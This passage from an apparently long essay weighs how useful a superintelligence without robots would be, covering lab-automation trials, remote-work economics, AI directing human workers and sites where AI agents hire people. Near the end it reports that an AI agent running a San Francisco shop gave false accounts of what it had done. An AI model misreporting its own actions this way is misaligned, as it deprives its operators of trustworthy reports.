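So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real benefit from AI. Even if AI had doubled the odds of success, the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting it. The AI group got further through most of the intermediate steps, and 69% of them succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% of the others. Combining all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimate that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.7 to 2.6.

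The trial is evidence of a shortage of practical knowledge as well as manual skill. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, which makes sense if a beginner needs to see how someone holds a pipette or what healthy cells look like. But the models also often recommended the wrong materials for one task, and beginners didn't know enough to notice. About 40% of the AI group never uploaded a photograph, so the models had no images of what was going wrong.

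Four new leading models came out while the trial was running (METR, 2026). One was GPT-5, which participants had for only the last two weeks. Within months, GPT-5 had proposed the 79-fold improvement that Red Queen Bio's scientists confirmed. Improving a procedure for experts is a different task from teaching it to beginners, but the contrast suggests that AI advice is far more useful to people who can already do the work.

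Later models probably give more accurate advice, and a model that watched the bench through a camera could correct mistakes as they happened. This should help most with mistakes such as choosing the wrong materials or missing warning signs, and less with a shaky hand, which takes practice to correct. Repeating the trial with 2026 models, and with both beginners and experienced technicians, would show how much of the gap better advice can close.

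### Which was scarcer?

The people who run these laboratories disagree about whether intelligence or experiments limit discovery more. Andrew Beam, Lila's chief technology officer, told Scientific American that most discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize are limited by intelligence, and that brute force will only get you a slightly better drug. Jason Kelly puts more weight on experiments because, he says, most important science happens "in the world of atoms". Brad Ringeisen, who directs the Innovative Genomics Institute in California, is frustrated that 90% of experiments fail. He thinks the way forward is either to run far more experiments or to build better models of disease so that fewer fail.

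Both sides can find support in the projects so far.

| Project | Scarcer input | Why |
|---|---|---|
| A-Lab | Thinking, especially interpretation | The dispute was about what the samples were |
| Ginkgo | Hands | The search needed tens of thousands of similar mixtures |
| Red Queen Bio | Thinking | Scientists could test all 57 protocols by hand |
| Molecule.one | Thinking at first, then hands | The idea needed few tests, but showing how widely it works needed thousands |
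| Hong and colleagues' trial | Skilled hands and practical knowledge | Beginners with AI rarely finished |

The conclusion about Ginkgo is the least certain, because a better scientist might have found the same recipe with far fewer mixtures. Even there, fixed machines could fill the shortage. A general-purpose robot could have prepared chemicals and loaded plates, but it might not have saved much money. Smith and colleagues note that chemicals and disposable supplies, rather than staff, make up most of the cost of experiments in such a laboratory.

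## How useful would superintelligence be without robots of its own?

In the automated laboratories described so far, people or fixed machines handled the samples for the AI. A superintelligence with no robots would depend on them too, which might make it much less useful than one with bodies. The argument for that view has three premises:

1. Most valuable work is physical.
2. AI can't do physical work without robots.
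3. Nobody else will do it well enough on AI's behalf.

The argument depends on all three. For example, if people could do physical work well enough by following an AI's instructions, a superintelligence would lose little by having no robots.

### How much work is physical?

The best-known estimate of how many jobs can be done from home dates from the start of the Covid pandemic. Dingel and Neiman (2020), in *How Many Jobs Can be Done at Home?*, estimated that 37% of American jobs could be, and a lower share in poorer countries. Those American jobs account for 46% of the country's wages, so on average they pay about 45% more than the rest. According to Chicago Booth's *Does Hybrid Work, Work?*, the two economists regard 37% as an upper bound.

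In Epoch AI's *Consequences of automating remote work*, Matthew Barnett had a language model label each task in a US government database of occupations as remote or not. It labelled 34% of tasks as remote, but only 13% of occupations had all five of their most important tasks labelled remote. Most jobs are therefore a mixture of remote and non-remote tasks, and an AI without a body could take over part of them.

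The McKinsey Global Institute's *Agents, robots, and us* (Yee, Madgavkar and colleagues, 2025) gives a much higher estimate, that about two-thirds of American working hours require no physical abilities. The gap arises because a lot of nonphysical work, such as teaching a class, is usually done in person. A superintelligence could teach through a screen, though parents might still want an adult in the room.

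Most work in the United States isn't physical, and the jobs people can do from home pay better than other jobs. Most work may be physical in countries where most people work on farms or in workshops.

### What would unlimited thinking be worth?

Physical work could still matter more than its share suggests, because other work depends on it. In CEPR's *How many jobs can be done at home?*, Dingel and Neiman warn that jobs people can do at home probably complement jobs they can't. An architect's drawings, for instance, aren't much use without builders.

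Economists describe this with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), which measures how easily one kind of work can replace another. When σ is close to zero, the two are like left and right shoes, and extra left shoes are useless. Suppose AI supplies unlimited amounts of work that now makes up a share a of all inputs. If σ is below 1, output can grow at most by a factor of

(1 / (1 − a))^(σ / (1 − σ))

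| σ | AI supplies 34% of inputs | AI supplies 50% of inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.1 times | 1.2 times |
| 0.5 | 1.5 times | 2 times |
| 0.7 | 2.6 times | 5 times |

If σ is above 1, there is no ceiling at all.

This explains why economists who agree about what AI will be able to do can disagree widely about its economic value. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) describes a calculation by Charles Jones in which AI replaces all cognitive labour, which makes up half of all inputs, and GDP rises by only 19%. The formula gives 19% if σ is 0.2, the value that Bayesian Investor blames for almost all of the slow growth in Jones's forecasts. Barnett's pessimistic case uses 0.5. He also assumes that half of the people whose remote work disappears switch to in-person work, which raises the ceiling from 1.5 to about 1.9 times the economy's original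 size, so the economy roughly doubles. In the case he considers more likely, σ is 10 and the economy grows more than tenfold.

Barnett's main evidence for a high value comes from the pandemic. About a third of American workers switched to working remotely, yet GDP fell by only 9.2% between the end of 2019 and the second quarter of 2020. This is weak evidence, because the jobs that moved online were the ones best suited to it, while surgeons and cleaners still had to work in person. Government spending also propped up the economy. And having accountants work from home doesn't show what would happen if there were a thousand times as many of them.

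Values below 1 therefore seem more realistic for the first few years, before companies have had time to reorganise. A gain of 10% to 100% would still be enormous by normal standards, but much smaller than one might expect from unlimited intelligence.

### Research or everything else?

Ege Erdil and Barnett argue in Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* that a superintelligence should contribute far more by automating ordinary work, such as office work, than through research. They calculate that research and development produced only about 20% of the growth in American labour productivity since 1988. About half came from capital, or more and better equipment per worker, and the rest from things like better management and the spread of existing knowledge. The United States also spends about 20 times as much on labour in general as on research labour.

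Erdil and Barnett add that research requires more than reasoning. Of the 14 tasks in a medical scientist's job, they judge that abstract reasoning is enough for only six, such as writing papers and grant applications. Those six include only one of the five most important tasks; the others include handling toxic materials safely and preparing tissue samples. They conclude that by the time AI can do all of a scientist's job, it will already have automated many other jobs.

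*Will explosive growth stem primarily from AI R&D*, a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that companies have unusually good reasons to automate AI research early, because its researchers are very expensive, regulators mostly leave them alone, and one brilliant idea makes up for many bad ones. It also argues that research could matter more strategically than economically, since better chips or weapons add more to a country's power than to its GDP. A commenter points out that a cure for cancer would be worth much more to humanity than its effect on the economy would suggest.

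The 20% figure also probably understates the importance of research. Workers became more productive partly because people invented better equipment. The figure also describes a world where researchers were scarce. By one set of estimates that Erdil and Barnett cite, a 1% increase in research spending raises output by about 0.3%, half as much as a 1% increase in labour. But a superintelligence without robots might increase research effort a thousandfold while adding no manual workers. If the 0.3% relationship held over that range, output would eventually rise about eightfold. It probably wouldn't hold, because laboratories would run out of space and equipment, but how much AI can increase an input still matters as much as the value of each extra unit.

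### Using the machines that already exist

AI mostly can't do physical work without robots, but it can operate machines it doesn't own. Yee and colleagues estimate that existing machines could in theory do the work that takes up 13% of American working hours. Their estimate covers any machine that does physical work, from factory arms to self-driving vehicles, including technology shown only in a laboratory.

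A superintelligence could also get more out of old equipment, because reprogramming a factory robot would take almost none of an engineer's time. This wouldn't help much with plumbing or nursing, where the work is different each time and no machine is already in place.

### AI-directed human labour

The remaining premise, that nobody else will do the work well enough, may be wrong. People already do nearly all of the world's physical work, and a superintelligence could direct them. In Forethought's description, workers would wear phones with cameras and microphones, so the AI could see what each person was doing and give specific advice through an earpiece. It could use the recordings to find improvements for a whole factory. It could also coordinate thousands of people on one project and change the plan as soon as something went wrong.

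Davidson and Hadshar estimate that this could increase physical output about tenfold, though they call their article a rough research note. The estimate multiplies three factors:

| Source of the gain | Forethought's estimate | More cautious guess |
|---|---|---|
| More productive workers | 2 | 1.4 |
| Better-run firms | 3 | 2 |
| More manual workers | 2 | 1.15 |
| All three together | 12, rounded to about 10 | 3.2 |

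**More productive workers.** American labourers earn between $13 and $26 an hour, and studies within firms find that the best workers produce 1.5 to 2 times as much as the average. Davidson and Hadshar assume that AI could make everyone about as productive as the best workers. But pay also varies with the local cost of living, and output depends partly on strength, stamina and years of practice, which advice through an earpiece can't supply. If advice closed half of the gap, workers would produce about 1.4 times as much. However, a superintelligence might find methods that even the best workers don't know.

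**Better-run firms.** The top firms are about three times as productive as the average firm. Good management is one reason, but they may also have newer machines and better workers. If they do have better workers, including that advantage here would count it twice. Closing half of the productivity gap would double output.

**More manual workers.** If AI did all the office work, former office workers could take manual jobs. On McKinsey's numbers, doubling physical work would require more than half of all non-physical hours to switch, which seems a lot to expect, especially of older office workers. If half of displaced remote workers switched, as Barnett assumes, the in-person workforce would grow by only about 26%. Output would grow by less, because the new workers would have to share the existing tools and buildings. Erdil and Barnett estimate that 1% more labour adds about 0.6% to output,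 so 26% more workers would add about 15%.

The cautious column is also guesswork, but tripling physical output without new robots would be extraordinary. Research would benefit too, because better technicians and better-run laboratories would together make hands-on work 2.8 times as fast. In the earlier example of a project that was 60% hands-on work, superintelligence alone gave a speed-up of 1.2, and adding robots raised it to 3.8. Adding well-directed people instead of robots would raise it from 1.2 to 2.4.

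### AI systems that already hire people

RentAHuman, a website that lets AI agents hire people for physical tasks, launched in February 2026. Semafor's *AI agents turn to humans for manual labor tasks* reports that an agent helping to run a convention noticed that beer was running low and paid someone to deliver more. *Hire a human* (Pérez Colomé, 2026) describes an odder job in Porto, which paid €9 for walking slowly in circles outside the city hall for ten minutes, with no explanation.

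Most of RentAHuman's customers are people. *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings* (YeckehZaare, 2026) examined 779 tasks from a single day in May, all but one of them on RentAHuman. The requester was labelled as a human for 676 tasks and as an agent or bot for 72, which were posted under only 20 names. Fewer than half of the 779 tasks required physical action. *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (2026) found that 32.7% of 303 early posts came through software rather than the website. That share may be higher than the share labelled as agents or bots partly because people can use software to post their own jobs.

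Demand also seems much smaller than supply. RentAHuman's page *Hire humans for any task* now advertises more than 787,000 profiles, about 800 for every listing that YeckehZaare's searches returned. Many profiles may be inactive, and the searches probably missed some listings, but a shortage of people willing to do simple jobs is clearly not holding the site back.

An employer that can't see the work also has to check that it was done. In YeckehZaare's sample, employers asked for photographs as proof in 37% of listings and for proof of identity in 31%. A camera on the worker would make checking easier but would considerably reduce the worker's privacy.

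In a more ambitious experiment, the owners of Andon Market, a gift shop in San Francisco, gave an AI agent called Luna $100,000, a three-year lease and the goal of making a profit, according to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*. Bloomberg's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026) reports that Luna chooses the products and sets the prices. Luna also advertised jobs, interviewed applicants and hired two full-time workers. It made mistakes with their schedules and placed large unnecessary orders. OECD's *AI Store Manager Lies, Surveils Workers, and Makes Erroneous Decisions* (2026), an AI-generated incident summary, adds that Luna gave false accounts of what it had done and tried to hire someone in Afghanistan.

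These cases show that AI can recruit and instruct people, but none of them compares an AI manager with a human one, so they don't show that people work better under AI. A fair test would give AI managers to half of 20 similar shops or warehouses and compare output per worker after a year. Until someone runs such a test, Forethought's tenfold estimate has no direct evidence behind it.

### Hired laboratories

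For research, hiring a contract laboratory makes more sense than hiring strangers through a website, because the laboratory already has the equipment, trained staff and safety permits. The AI could send it protocols and get data back, much as GPT-5 did with Red Queen Bio's scientists.

Companies already separate design from manufacturing on a huge scale. In their debate, Cotra and Lee discuss Google, which designs its own AI chips but has TSMC manufacture them in Taiwan. Google can benefit from good designs without owning a chip factory, though it has to compete with other customers for TSMC's production capacity.

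The main drawback is delay. Suppose an experiment takes three days at the bench, but a contract laboratory needs two weeks to schedule it, run it and send the results. Ten experiments in a row would take 20 weeks instead of about four. A superintelligence could avoid some of this delay by planning many experiments at once, or by paying a laboratory to work only for it. The number of laboratories would then limit it, and building more takes time even with plenty of money.

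Robots could replace some of the hired technicians, but they would need laboratories too. Their clearest advantage would be working nights and weekends.

### What could go wrong with borrowed hands

**Consent.** Lee thinks an AI could run a whole society by directing people through cameras and earpieces a decade or more before robots could do everything people do at a reasonable cost. But he doesn't think people would put up with it, and he hopes they wouldn't. Many would probably accept an AI's advice on repairing a boiler but object to an AI timing their toilet breaks. The productivity gains may depend on the kind of constant monitoring that people dislike most.

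**Law.** JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026) points out that an AI agent has no legal identity, so a worker it fails to pay may not know whether to sue the developer, the account's owner or the website. Companies can avoid this problem by employing the workers themselves. Andon Labs, the company behind Andon Market, does so and guarantees their pay, according to Fortune (2026). Rules on who may do electrical work or handle dangerous materials are harder to get around, since they apply no matter how good the AI's instructions are.

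Some skills are hard to put into words, and beginners with AI advice rarely finished the laboratory tasks in Hong and colleagues' trial. Surgeons would need years of training even with perfect advice, so a superintelligence would do better to direct people who already have the skill. Recordings might help it learn what good work looks like. Tom's Hardware's *AI lab offers free plumbing and HVAC repairs across three cities* describes tradespeople who wear sensors while they work, although the purpose is to train robots rather than people.

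There are far more people than robots. Suppose the world had ten million robots and each did the work of six average people, as Forethought assumes. Together they would do the work of 60 million people, or about 2% of the more than three billion who have jobs. AI could add as much by making a billion manual workers 6% more productive. So in the first few years after superintelligence, directing people well would probably increase physical production more than robots could. Later, robots would add more, because their number can keep doubling, unlike the number of workers.

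Only some of these limits would slow research much. Laboratory staff already follow written protocols and keep detailed records, so following an AI's plan would be a smaller change for them than for builders. There are also far fewer laboratory staff than builders to persuade.

### A route through very small machines

A superintelligence might not need ordinary robots even in the long run, if its laboratory work led to the tiny self-copying machines that Cotra considers possible. Forethought treats such machines as the last stage of the industrial explosion it describes, and suggests this stage would be fast because small things generally reproduce more quickly than large ones. Some bacteria double in hours, fruit flies in days and rats in about six weeks.

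Living things prove that small self-copying machines are possible, but fruit flies can't make computer chips, and Forethought accepts that they may be too weak and simple to rebuild an economy. Lee notes, in discussing the human body, that aeroplanes outdo birds in some respects, but engineers are nowhere near building an artificial bird that can land on a branch. The comparison applies to self-copying machines too. Developing them would also take many rounds of physical experiments, and nobody knows how many a superintelligence could skip. The possibility of such machines makes it risky to assume that AI without robots will stay dependent on people, but it isn't a good basis for a forecast.

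### Capable robots with only today's AI

The opposite case is a world with good general-purpose robots but no superintelligence. Robot control would have to improve a great deal, but AI would otherwise be no better than it was in 2026.

Such robots would be very valuable. Forethought's estimate that a robot could do $240,000 of work a year assumes that AI doubles its output by directing it to work as well as the most productive people. Without that doubling, a robot working day and night at an average person's pace would do $120,000 of work a year. Yee and colleagues put the price of an advanced, safe humanoid in the United States at $150,000 to $500,000, so at that rate it would pay for itself in 15 months to just over four years, not counting repairs. They think the price would have to fall to between $20,000 and $50,000 for wide adoption.

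McKinsey's figures also allow a rough comparison of what each technology would add:

| | Physical work | Non-physical work |
|---|---|---|
| Share of American working hours | 35% | 65% |
| Share that 2025 technology could do in theory | 13% | 44% |
| Share left for better machines | 22% | 21% |

By this measure, perfect robots and perfect AI would add about the same. But AI agents have improved a lot since November 2025, so the share that better AI could still add is probably smaller now, which makes robots seem more valuable.

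But hours of work are a poor measure of superintelligence's value, because they count only work that people already do. A general-purpose robot would be about as capable as an ordinary adult, so ten million of them would be like adding ten million workers who never slept. A superintelligence could solve problems that no number of ordinary adults could. Comparing hours therefore works best for jobs like cleaning offices and processing invoices, and worst for research.

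The value of each technology also depends on what could replace it. A laboratory without robots can hire technicians, and plenty of people can do the job. In place of superintelligence, it can hire the best scientists and give them today's AI, which has already proved theorems that everyone else had failed to prove. How far this would fall short of superintelligence depends on how often the laboratory's problems are like those theorems, where the AI can check its own answers, and how often they require the kind of judgement that today's models lack.
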